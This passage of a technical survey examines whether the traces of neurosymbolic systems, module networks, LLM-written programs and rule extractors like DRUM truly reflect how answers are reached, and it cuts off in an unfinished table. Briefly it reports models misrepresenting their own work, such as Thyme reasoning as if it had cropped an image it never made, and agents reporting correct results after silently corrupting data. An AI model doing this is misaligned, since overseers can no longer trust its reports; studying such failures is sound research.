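The number of shortcuts depends heavily on how the network reads its input. Suppose the input is two handwritten bits and the answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads both bits together can map each of the four inputs to either of the two bit pairs with the correct XOR, which gives 16 maps, 15 of them shortcuts. If one shared reader handles each bit separately, it can only read the bits correctly, invert them, always report 0 or always report 1. The last two fail because they always give an XOR of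 0. Inverting both bits leaves their XOR unchanged, so this shortcut gets every answer right while its trace misreports every bit, and no amount of further data can remove it.

Shortcuts are easier to rule out with addition. Suppose a shared reader learns digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out. Only 5 doubled makes 10, so the reader must read 5 correctly. It must then also read 4 and 3 correctly to get 4 + 5 = 9 and 5 + 3 = 8, and 2 correctly to get 3 + 2 = 5.

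If the data include every digit paired with itself, a shared reader that gets all the sums right must read all ten digits correctly. This doesn't work for XOR, because 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 give the same answer. In 2023, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth turned this observation into a theorem that applies when repeating a symbol k times gives a different answer for each symbol. Under that condition, as the error rate e on the answers approaches zero, the error rate on the symbols must also shrink, at worst in proportion to e^(1/k). For pairs of digits this is the square root of e, so the error rate may still be noticeably higher on the symbols than on the answers.

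### The experiments of 2023

Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog alongside Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, two methods that penalize a network during training for breaking the rules. They trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 models of it that fitted the answers almost perfectly. In the first task, which was to say whether three bits contained an odd number of ones, all 30 models of each system learned a shortcut, even though the training data included every combination. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, with all 100 pairs in the data, the share of models with a shortcut was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

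Changing the models to process each symbol separately reduced the share to zero on both tasks. This could happen because a network that processes three bits at once has 65,535 possible shortcuts, while a single network applied to each bit in turn has none. Inverting all three bits would not work as a shortcut, because it turns an odd number of ones into an even number.

Reading the digits separately was not enough to prevent shortcuts when the training data were incomplete. In another test, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, each made up of two even or two odd digits. Marconato and colleagues scored the results with F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The three systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but no higher than 0.3 on the digits, which means they were adding digits they had almost always misread.

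The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 symbols and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the symbols. When the training data included concept labels, its symbol score rose to 60.5 and its action score fell to 68.2.

Shortcuts do not account for the whole gap between 39.4 and 100. A network that learned its symbols entirely from concept labels reached only 60.3, so many of the symbols are hard to recognize, and some of the annotations were poor. But the system that learned from actions alone scored about 21 points lower than that network. For certain actions, it gave every scene the same combination of symbols, as one would expect from a shortcut.

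### Finding shortcuts with a constraint solver

A developer would prefer to know about shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) start with the rules and the intended interpretation of the symbols, then use a solver to search for any other interpretation that satisfies the same rules.

In their first example, a system learns the digits 0 to 3 from the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Even if each digit must get a different number, eight readings fit both sums. One is correct, and the other seven are shortcuts. If someone fixes the correct reading of 1, the reading of 2 follows, and 0 and 3 are either correct or swapped. Fixing 0 as well leaves only the correct reading.

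A task can have a reasoning shortcut even if no two symbols can trade places. Takemura and colleagues show this with three symbols in a cycle, where the rules require only that each be one step after the last, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. Moving all three along by one step breaks no rule, even though swapping any two does.

They ran the solver on eight benchmark tasks, stopping at 10,000 shortcuts. If they found any, a repair program fixed the meaning of one symbol at a time until no shortcut was left. The table shows five of the tasks.

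| Task | Symbols | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if every symbol must differ | Symbols fixed in the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition with four sums | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition with even or odd pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Patterns of shapes (Kandinsky) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |

The search was quick, taking about half a second or less per task, but the repairs are less encouraging. The program fixed the meanings of all 21 symbols in the driving task and all eight in the shape patterns, so the rules alone determined none of them. On a second driving benchmark, it failed to remove the shortcuts. Fixing a symbol's meaning is also easier in a solver than in a network. A network will usually need labelled pictures of pedestrians to learn to read them as "pedestrian".

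The figures for driving and shapes may be too pessimistic, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples for each of those tasks, and a full training set could rule out many of the shortcuts. They also proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case, and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.

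### Labels, extra rules and extra tasks

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they are expensive, and a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations of symbols and still get the others wrong. On the even and odd digit pairs, concept labels alone left DeepProbLog's score for the digits at 0.1. Marconato and colleagues raised it to 88.0 by adding a penalty that encourages the network to use all its symbols. With the same combination, Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.6, but Semantic Loss scored only 41.5.

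Adding a rule takes less work, if a suitable one exists. Developers could give the driving system a rule that a light is never red and green at once. If the network recognizes green lights, reporting a pedestrian at a green light as a red light would then break that rule, so the shortcut would fail on any such picture. In arithmetic, developers have no similar rule to add because the rule of addition is already complete, so they can only add more sums.

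*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) measured how much adding training examples helps. The systems first learned the digits 0 to 4 from four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Two wrong readings of the digits also fit these sums, and both get only 0 and 1 right. NeurASP, which combines a neural network with a logic solver, recognized 41.1% of the digits, as did the paper's own method, which encodes the rules as matrices. That is almost exactly the share of 0s and 1s among the test images. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 rules out both wrong readings, and accuracy rose to 97.4% for NeurASP and 68.3% for the matrix method. When 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 were added as well, both exceeded 99%. So even when only the correct reading fits, a system may need more examples to find it.

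DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout, and Takemura and Inoue conclude that it struggled to escape its initial shortcut. That seems doubtful, because every reading that fits the four sums gets 0 and 1 right, so a shortcut would score about 41%. A score near zero suggests training failed in some other way or something was wrong with the set-up.

The same paper shows that a system can obey an extra rule without learning anything from it. Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. Semantic Loss never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so the rule never applied. It therefore satisfied the rule every time but recognized none of the 6s, while the matrix method recognized 92.3% of them.

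Training on several tasks at once can also rule out wrong readings, since the symbols have to work for all of them. In one of the 2023 experiments, three systems that learned only to add three particular pairs of digits scored almost zero on recognizing the digits. When they learned only to multiply the pairs, they scored between 38 and 78. When they learned both tasks together, all three scored above 98.

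It is easy to choose tasks that fail to rule out shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues show in their introduction that, with the examples 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, also asking which digit is larger leaves a shortcut. They recommend asking for the product instead, and state that this leaves only the correct reading. But a system that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both the sums and the products right, because neither depends on the order of the digits. Forcing the correct reading of these examples would take all three questions: the sum, the product, and which digit is larger.

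### Making the system unsure of its symbols

If a shortcut can't be removed, the trace can at least include a warning. BEARS, a method published in 2024, trains several networks on the same task and pushes them towards different interpretations of the symbols. The networks agree where the rules and data allow only one interpretation, but elsewhere one network may label a pedestrian as a red light while another labels a red light as a pedestrian. Their averaged predictions are then uncertain for both symbols but confident for the green light. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough in practice.

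This leaves the shortcuts in place, but the trace better reflects how uncertain the symbols are. "Red light, 50%; pedestrian, 50%" describes the scene poorly, but a reader can see not to rely on either symbol, and a developer can see which symbols to label first. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence that a symbol is reliable, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

A single network often cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the XOR system is given a 1 and a 0 and cannot determine whether its reader is inverted. It should give a probability of 0.5 to the pair (1, 0) and 0.5 to (0, 1). But many systems treat their symbols as independent and can only give each bit a 0.5 chance of being 1. They then give (1, 1) a probability of 0.25, although it leads to the wrong answer. Such a system therefore cannot be both accurate and suitably uncertain. Van Krieken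 and colleagues proved in 2025 that this problem affects most designs that assume independence.

### Explaining the symbols as well as the answer

Ordinary symbolic traces start where the network stops. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, proposed a second layer that explains the network's symbols too. They use abductive explanations. Such an explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the answer whatever the other inputs are, and from which nothing can be dropped. If κ is the system and v the actual input, a set X of features explains the answer when

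for every input z, if z_i = v_i for all i in X, then κ(z) = κ(v).

In one example, a system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and outputs that the first is not greater than the second. The first layer of the explanation needs only the two leading bits, because a three-bit number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. For each of those bits, the second layer finds a minimal set of pixels in the image that guarantees the network's reading. A plain trace would list all six bits without giving a reason for any of them.

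The full guarantee requires checking every possible image, which takes too much computation for most networks, so the pixel layer can use a weaker version that covers only images within a chosen distance of the original. The method also assumes that the network processes each part of the input separately. This works for a row of digits, but a driving system that finds lights and pedestrians in one picture would first have to split the picture into parts.

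The more important limit for reasoning shortcuts is that the second layer can correctly explain why the network produced a symbol even when the symbol is wrong. In another example from Paul and colleagues, a puzzle based on Pac-Man, a network classifies each cell of a grid as empty, a ghost, the player or a flag, and a program computes the length of the shortest path from the player to the flag that avoids the ghosts. That path is equally long in both directions, so a network trained only on path lengths could swap the player and the flag without ever causing a wrong answer. The two-layer explanation would then give a sound proof that certain pixels make the network classify a cell as a flag, even though the picture shows the player there.

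Still, a person who sees that the pixels given as evidence for "flag" show the player can spot the shortcut, which they could not do from the list of symbols alone. This works only if the pixels are recognizable, and a minimal set that is enough for the network may look like scattered dots to a human.

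## Neural module networks and programs that reach the right answer by the wrong steps

DeepProbLog and similar systems apply one fixed set of rules to every input. A question-answering system usually can't, because different questions call for different steps. In program induction, a parser, usually a neural network, turns the question into a short program, and an executor runs the program on an image, a text or a table. The trace is the program and the result of each step.

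*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2023) gives the example question "Are there both ties and glasses in the picture?" In the selection step, a language model writes a program to answer it. In the execution step, the program locates and counts the ties, does the same for the glasses, and outputs "yes" if both counts are above zero.

Comparing a count with zero is ordinary code, which does the same thing every time. Locating ties takes a neural network, which may or may not find ties. In a neural module network, a design that Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, the steps that read the image or text are themselves networks, called modules. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

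equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

It is true if there are as many black dogs as dogs. But "find" and "filter" are only names that the designer chose, and the modules have to learn to perform those operations in training.

### Checking each module's output

Earlier researchers had mostly judged such modules by looking at a few examples. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured them systematically on two datasets. In NLVR2, the system receives two photographs and a sentence and determines whether the sentence is true. DROP contains questions about text passages. Many of the questions require sorting or arithmetic, such as finding the longest touchdown in a football report. The researchers supplied the correct programs when they scored the modules, so parsing errors could not affect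 the scores.

Experts drew the boxes that each module should output for 536 NLVR2 examples. For find[dogs], they drew a box around every dog, and for filter[black], they kept only the boxes around black dogs. Annotators marked the words in the passage that each module should select for 215 DROP questions.

The visual system uses 36 candidate boxes per image, and each module gives every box a probability. Subramanian and colleagues counted a box as chosen if its probability was above 0.5, and as correct if it overlapped well enough with a box that an expert had drawn. They reported F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The candidate boxes didn't always fit the experts' boxes, so the best possible score was 0.89.

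In the text system, a module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. Its score is

−Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that falls on the i-th correct phrase, and lower is better. If a module should find two touchdowns and gives them 0.5 and 0.1, it scores 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. Even a perfect module would score 1.39 here, because it has to divide its probability between two phrases.

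The basic visual system judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as the same underlying network without any modules (71.7%). Its modules scored only 0.11. In one example, the count module gave the correct answer, three, although the find module had given meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes.

### How a flexible module absorbs its neighbours' work

Training had rewarded the system only for correct final answers. The basic count module received the boxes' probabilities and their visual features, the numbers that describe what each box contains. These features came from a network that had already processed the whole sentence together with the images, so they could carry information that the boxes shown in the trace did not. A flexible count module could therefore learn to count the black dogs by itself, with little help from find and filter.

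One remedy is a count module that only adds up the probabilities. If the right count is one, the earlier modules have to produce probabilities that add up to about one. But twenty boxes at 5% each also add up to one, and two overlapping boxes around the same dog count it twice. Subramanian and colleagues therefore also tried a module that merges overlapping boxes and ignores unlikely ones, still without access to the visual features.

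Restricting the count module doesn't stop find from also doing the filtering. If find[dogs] selects only the black dogs and filter[black] lets everything through, the count is the same as if each module had done its own step. This can happen because the network's internal representation of "dogs" also carries information about nearby words, such as "black". Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the other words to prevent this. In one example, find[llamas] had missed every llama, presumably because it was selecting only llamas that were eating, but it found them once the other words were blanked out.

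They also trained the find and filter modules directly on simpler questions, such as "Are there any red cars?", from a dataset with labelled objects.

| Visual system | Accuracy | Module score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Count module with visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module that merges boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Merging, other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 |
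| Merging, direct training | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Merging, both measures | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best version lost 2.5 points of accuracy but raised the module score from 0.11 to 0.47, still only about half the maximum possible. The relative gain was smaller, from 0.25 to 0.62, when Subramanian and colleagues stopped penalizing chosen boxes that partly overlapped the right object.

On DROP, simple heuristics identified the numbers and dates that certain modules should find. Training on this extra supervision improved the module score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) and raised the answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. A version without sorting and comparison modules had a worse module score, 8.4, because find[touchdown] then had to pick out the longest touchdown by itself. In systems that had to learn their programs without examples, adding a module that reads the answer straight from the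 passage raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the module score from 6.9 to 9.5.

These scores measure agreement with human annotators, which is not quite the same as faithfulness, so Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by human-supplied answers applies. The find module scored 0.71 on average for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins. A module can score low because it looks for safety pins and misses them, or because it performs a different task from the one the program states, such as looking for llamas that are eating. Only the second error makes the program a false description of the method.

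More faithful modules didn't always generalize better. On images, the least faithful system tended to do best on unfamiliar kinds of program. On text, by contrast, supervising the modules raised a system's score from 32.3 to 78.3. Subramanian and colleagues had trained it on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than".

### Counting cubes instead of red cubes

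Even if every module works correctly, the parser may choose the wrong program. Writing correct programs by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often train parsers on questions and answers alone. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) describes this as maximizing the total probability of the programs that return the right answer, much as DeepProbLog does with assignments of symbols. A spurious program is one that gets the right answer by steps that don't match the question.

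Suppose the question is "How many red cubes?" and the scene contains three red cubes and a blue ball. A second scene contains two red cubes, one green cube and two red balls. Three programs give these answers:

| Program | First scene | Second scene |
|---|---|---|
| count(filter[red](filter[cube](scene))) | 3 | 2 |
| count(filter[cube](scene)) | 3 | 3 |
| count(filter[red](scene)) | 3 | 4 |

In the first scene, every cube is red and every red object is a cube, so training rewards all three programs equally. Only the top program gives the right answer in the second scene. Training the parser on more scenes in which every cube is red would never reveal the error in the program that counts all cubes.

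That program's trace still accurately shows that the system counted cubes without checking their colour, so a careful reader could spot the mistake even in the first scene. The basic neural module network is harder to check because its program can contain a "filter[red]" step that looks right but does nothing.

Spurious programs also harm training. In an example from *From Language to Programs* (2017), training on one would teach the parser that "man in the yellow hat" refers to someone in a red shirt. One of the paper's domains has more than 10¹⁵ well-formed programs, and only a few follow the instructions.

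The usual defence is to test each program on more than one scene. The dataset in the abstract-examples paper pairs each sentence with four images, and a program that guessed at random would judge all four correctly only one time in sixteen. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) instead rewards the parser for translating the same phrase into similar steps in related sentences. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) run the candidate programs on many inputs and discard those whose results differ greatly from the majority's. This doesn't help if most of the candidates share the same mistake.

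### Programs written by language models

A language model can write these programs after seeing a few examples, without training on answers. The programs help developers find errors. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 samples per task and found that incorrect programs were the main source of error on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, affecting 16% of the samples. But an analysis of errors leaves out faulty programs that happen to give the right answer.

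*ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined programs that reach the right answer by the wrong steps. Two experienced Python programmers graded 100 programs that had answered GQA questions correctly. In the paper's summary, 33% of the programs are incorrect, but in its detailed results 77% are fully correct, which leaves 23% with faults. Both figures are rough because the graders agreed only moderately.

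To catch faulty programs, Panagopoulou and colleagues test them on automatically generated pictures. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of pictures, each with the answer a correct program should give. An image generator draws the pictures, and the system runs five candidate programs on five of them and keeps the program that does best. The share of programs with faults fell from 23% to 14%, and average accuracy across three datasets rose by 11.4 points. About a quarter of the generated pictures didn't match their expected answers, most often because an object was missing.

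*GeoScope* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using questions about very large aerial and satellite images. Its researchers wrote 150 reference programs by hand and judged, without looking at the answers, whether the system's programs expressed every condition in the question. Only 27 of 60 counting programs did. Of the other 33, 16 left out a place named in the question, for example by reducing "the parking lot in the lower right" to "the lower right".

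The system answered 41% of the counting questions correctly when the program was acceptable and 42% when it was faulty. When the researchers substituted their own programs on 30 counting questions, the number of correct answers stayed at 11. Some individual answers may have changed and cancelled out, but accuracy was almost useless for judging whether a program matched its question. Since more than half the answers were wrong even with acceptable programs, most of the errors probably came from the networks that processed the images. *CobraVPS* (2025) also found that logically correct code does not always give the right answer.

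### A second database

The same problem arises when a language model turns questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The usual test runs the generated query and a human-written reference query on one database and compares the results. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that passed even though it lacked the instruction to remove duplicates. The test database contained no duplicates, so the error didn't affect the result, as in the scene where every cube is red.

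*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a constraint solver to look for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which the generated query and the reference query give different results. Such a database serves the same purpose as the second scene in the cubes example. The paper tests ten systems on 1,533 questions. The system with the highest score on the usual test fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, because 207 of its queries had matched the reference only by coincidence.

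Most of those 207 queries were probably not wrong, though. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 and attributed the problem to the generated query in only 26% of cases, to an ambiguous question in 10%, and to the reference query in more than half. One reference query was supposed to find the youngest patient with an abnormal blood result by excluding two codes. An SQL error made it exclude only one, but on the test database it still returned the same birthday as the generated query. If the sample is representative, about 54 of the 207 queries were faulty, or 5% of those that had passed the usual test.

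A full data analysis has more steps than a single query, so more can go wrong unnoticed. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) warns that an agent can report the right result after silently corrupting the table it was working on or controlling for the wrong variables.

### Relevant crops and crops that matter

Some newer models write code that crops part of a picture, then look at the crop before they answer. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the crops showed what the question was about. They used V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, and had GPT-4o judge whether each crop contained a relevant object. They counted the model's tool use as faithful if at least one crop did.

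Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's met this standard. A third model, Thyme, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, but only 7.0% of its attempts combined a correct answer with a relevant crop. It rarely ran the cropping code, and often reasoned as if it had a cropped image it had never made.

Hou and colleagues then trained their own model, CodeV, by rewarding useful crops as well as correct answers. It matched DeepEyes in accuracy, at 84.8%, and raised the share of questions with both a correct answer and a relevant crop from 49.7% to 68.0%. On a harder set of very high-resolution images, CodeV answered 71.3% of questions correctly, but most of those answers came without a relevant crop, and only 13.3% of questions had both.

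A relevant crop may still have no effect on the answer. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) argues that many methods for scoring individual steps measure relevance instead of causal contribution. Hou and colleagues tested for such an effect by masking every crop before the model received it. The final answer changed in 9.6% of cases for CodeV, 5.2% for DeepEyes and 2.1% for Pixel-Reasoner.

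Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its crops, because masking them changed its written reasoning in 85.9% of cases and its later actions in 48.9%. But more than 90% of the answers stayed the same, which they attribute to CodeV switching to another route when a crop is useless, such as answering directly. The crop may still have influenced the answer in the original run, but it was seldom necessary, so the test doesn't justify presenting it in the trace as the basis for the answer.

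### Where the guarantee of exact execution ends

When an interpreter runs a program, the recorded result follows from the program and its input. When a language model only writes out what the code would do, the result may not follow from them. In an example from *Breaking the Chain* (2026), the model skips a step that should put a word in capitals.

The guarantee doesn't cover what happens inside a neural network when a line of the program calls one. Gupta and Kembhavi's system can pass a question such as "How many people are in the image?" to a network in a single step. *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (2025) shows the system handling a whole spatial question this way. The program then runs exactly as written, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it about how the network reached the answer.

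Sometimes the program doesn't produce the answer. Panagopoulou and colleagues note that researchers commonly send the question straight to a neural network when a program crashes. One model's programs averaged 48.3% accuracy with this fallback and 35.1% without it. So more than a quarter of the correct answers came from the fallback, and a trace showing only the failed program would give the wrong source for them.

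A language model may also misreport a correct result. The system in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) answers questions about Chicago crime records by running a query and having a language model put the result into words. When the answer was a single number, only 47% of the replies repeated it exactly. For longer results, the language model received only the first ten rows.

Executing a program also doesn't show why the parser chose it. If the trace for "How many red cubes?" has no colour step, the parser may have learned to ignore colour words, or its programming language may have no way to express colour. In *GeoScope*, 43 of 245 counting questions used words such as "between" that its programs could not represent. An investigator can change "red" to "blue" in the question and see whether the program changes. If it doesn't, the colour word did not affect which program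 the parser chose, but a separate check of what the language can express is needed to tell whether the cause is the parser or the language.

A system that picks among several candidates could record more of its selection step. In *ViUniT*, the rejected programs and their test scores explain why the winning program beat the other four, but not why the language model proposed those five.

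## Rules extracted from DRUM and from graph neural networks

A system that learns rules from a database may show rules that it never ran. A numerical model makes the prediction, and a separate procedure then turns the model's weights into readable rules. By contrast, when a system answers a question by running a program, the program in the trace has at least produced the recorded result. Researchers can sometimes prove whether extracted rules match the model, which is rarely possible for the traces in earlier sections.

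### Knowledge graphs and missing facts

A knowledge graph is a database of facts that each link two things by a named relation, such as contact(alice, bob). Even the largest graphs are incomplete, so researchers train models to predict the missing facts. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, give the example of a graph that contains Uber's office in New York and the location of New York in the United States, but not the fact that Uber has an office in the United States. A Datalog rule can fill the gap:

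officeInCountry(x, y) ← officeInCity(x, z) ∧ cityInCountry(z, y).

The conclusion is to the left of the arrow, and the body, which lists the conditions, is to the right. The letters are variables that can stand for anything in the graph. The rule fires if at least one city z fits, and the number of matching cities doesn't matter. Since the rule names no particular company, it also applies to companies added to the graph later.

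### How Neural-LP and DRUM score a path

Searching for good rules one by one is slow, because the number of possible rules grows quickly with their length. Yang and colleagues therefore built Neural-LP, which handles all the relations at once by giving each a weight at every step of a path through the graph. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

Suppose the model has to predict whether x is the uncle of y. At the first step it gives "brother" a weight of 0.6 and "husband" 0.4, and at the second step it gives "parent" 0.6 and "aunt" 0.4. Four paths then have these weights:

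| Path from x to y | Weight |
|---|---|
| x is the brother of y's parent | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| x is the brother of y's aunt | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| x is the husband of y's parent | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| x is the husband of y's aunt | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

To score a pair of people, the model adds up the weights of all the paths that connect them:

score(x, y) = Σ_r w(r) · n_r(x, y),

where w(r) is the weight of path type r and n_r(x, y) is the number of different paths of that type from x to y. The counting comes from the arithmetic. Each relation is a grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the relation holds, and multiplying two such grids counts the two-step paths. Yang and colleagues use the scores to rank possible answers. To get definite predictions, a developer can set a threshold and accept every fact that scores above it.

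The readable rules come from the same weights. A procedure multiplies the weights along each possible path, writes the path as a Datalog rule, and uses the product as the rule's confidence. The developer then keeps the rules whose confidence exceeds a cut-off.

The table also shows a weakness that Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) set out to fix in *DRUM*. The path to a parent's husband, who is usually a father, outranks the path to an aunt's husband, who is an uncle. This happens only because the wrong path shares a step with each of the two correct rules. They proved that such mixtures are unavoidable with a single set of weights. Their model uses several sets and adds up the scores, so one set can learn "brother, then parent" and another "husband, then aunt".

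Although the bad rule is wrong about uncles, it accurately describes the first model, since the path does add 0.24 to the score. Deleting the rule from the list would make the explanation more convincing but less faithful. DRUM instead changes the model itself, which is a better solution.

In both systems a neural network produces the weights, which depend only on the relation to be predicted and not on the people involved. The same paths, with the same weights, are therefore used for every pair, whereas the lender's system has a selector that picks a rule for each applicant. Sadeghian and colleagues call both systems "fully-interpretable" because neither relies on learned numerical descriptions of individual entities. The label reasonably describes what the systems are built from, but it doesn't show that the extracted rules give the same answers as the weighted sum.

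### Sound and complete rule sets

To compare the two, let M(D) be the set of facts that the model predicts from a dataset D, and R(D) the set that the rules derive from it. The rules are sound if

R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every dataset D,

so that they never derive anything the model doesn't predict. They are complete if

M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every dataset D,

so that they derive everything the model predicts. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, call a rule set faithful if it is both.

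They illustrate the two failures with a medical graph. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. A model predicts that she has flu but not tuberculosis. The rule that patients have every disease their symptoms indicate would derive both, so it is unsound for this model. An incomplete rule set might fail to derive flu, leaving a doctor with no explanation for the diagnosis.

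Both terms refer to the model, not to the world. If a model wrongly predicts that everyone has flu, the rule "everyone has flu" is still sound.

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik had already found both failures in Neural-LP, which they reported in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022). They complained that developers often claimed without justification that extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" a model. They also proposed a modified Neural-LP whose rules are always sound and complete. It classified facts about as well as the original on several benchmarks.

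### Two flu patients

Wang and colleagues use a very small model to show how the usual extraction goes wrong in DRUM. The model gives a weight of 1 to the path from a patient through a contact to a disease, and ignores everything else. Its threshold is 1.5, so it predicts flu for Alice if she has met two flu patients, which gives her a score of 2, but not if she has met only one, which gives her a score of 1.

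The extraction procedure finds one rule:

diagnose(x, y) ← contact(x, z) ∧ diagnose(z, y).

The rule's confidence is 1. If the developer sets the cut-off at 1.5, to match the model's threshold, the rule is excluded. The list is then empty and therefore incomplete, because it can't explain the model's prediction that Alice has flu after meeting two patients. If the developer lowers the cut-off to 0.9, the list includes the rule but is unsound, because the rule predicts flu after a single contact and the model does not. Every cut-off causes at least one of these problems.

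Several weak paths can have the same effect as two copies of one path. Suppose the uncle model has a threshold of 0.5, and Tom is the brother of both Ann's mother and her aunt. His score is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, so the model predicts he is Ann's uncle. None of the four rules has a confidence above 0.5, so a strict list would contain none of them.

### What Wang and colleagues proved

Wang and colleagues' first theorem is that the extracted rules are sound whenever the cut-off is at least as high as the model's threshold. A rule that passes such a cut-off has enough weight for one matching path to take the score over the threshold. Other paths cannot lower the score because DRUM has no negative weights. A lower cut-off does not guarantee soundness, and they construct a model for which every lower cut-off gives an unsound list.

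The second theorem is that for some DRUM models, no Datalog program is both sound and complete. In the flu model, suppose Alice has met two flu patients, Bob and Carol, whose names don't appear in the program. The model predicts that Alice has flu, so a complete program must derive it. Now suppose Bob and Carol are actually the same person. Merging them preserves every link, so any Datalog rule that fired before still fires, and the program still derives flu. But the model now counts only one patient and no longer predicts flu, so the program is unsound.

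The remedy is to let rules require that two variables stand for different things. For the flu model, the rule becomes

diagnose(x, y) ← contact(x, z₁) ∧ diagnose(z₁, y) ∧ contact(x, z₂) ∧ diagnose(z₂, y) ∧ z₁ ≠ z₂.

This rule fires only if Alice has met at least two flu patients, as the model requires. In general, ⌊β/w⌋ + 1 copies of a path with weight w are enough to exceed a threshold β, which for the flu model is ⌊1.5⌋ + 1 = 2. No rule needs to count higher than this, so the list of possible rules is finite. The third theorem is that an algorithm going through the whole list produces a sound and complete program for any DRUM model.

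However, the list is far too long to use. A graph with nine relations, each of which a path can follow in either direction, has 18 one-step paths and 324 two-step paths. A one-step path can connect two people at most once, so the algorithm treats it as either absent or present. Even if the algorithm never had to count above two for the two-step paths, it would have to check 2¹⁸ × 3³²⁴ combinations, or about 10¹⁶⁰, for each relation the model predicts.

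Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs less computation, for use on a fixed dataset. For each fact that the model predicts on that dataset, the algorithm collects all the paths between the two entities and turns them into one rule. The rules are sound on every dataset and derive all the model's predictions on the fixed one, but they may miss predictions on other datasets. They can also be long, because each rule lists every type of path that connects the two entities, even those that contributed little. Wang and colleagues warn that rules with so many conditions may be hard to interpret.

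### How much the usual rules miss

The flu model may be unusual, so Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens in trained models. They trained DRUM on twelve benchmarks from Freebase (a general knowledge graph), NELL (facts that software gathered from the web) and WordNet (a database of relations between words). They extracted rules in the usual way, with the cut-off equal to the threshold, and counted how many of the model's predictions the rules derived.

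Across four thresholds on each benchmark, the rules derived at most 6.25% of the model's predictions, and in several cases none. An auditor using these rules would have no explanation for at least 93% of the predictions. Lowering the cut-off would cover more predictions, but the rules would no longer be guaranteed to be sound.

Wang and colleagues also simplified the model to make rule extraction easier. SMDRUM replaces most of the sums with maximums, so ten matching paths count no more than one. It can still add up evidence from its separate sets of weights, and listing all their combinations can take too long. MMDRUM also takes a maximum over those sets, so a single rule must account for each prediction. For MMDRUM, the ordinary Datalog rules that score above the threshold are sound and complete, and extracting them took less than three minutes on every benchmark.

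Averaged over the four versions of each benchmark, the models' accuracy was as follows. The last row is one further dataset, about family relationships.

| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
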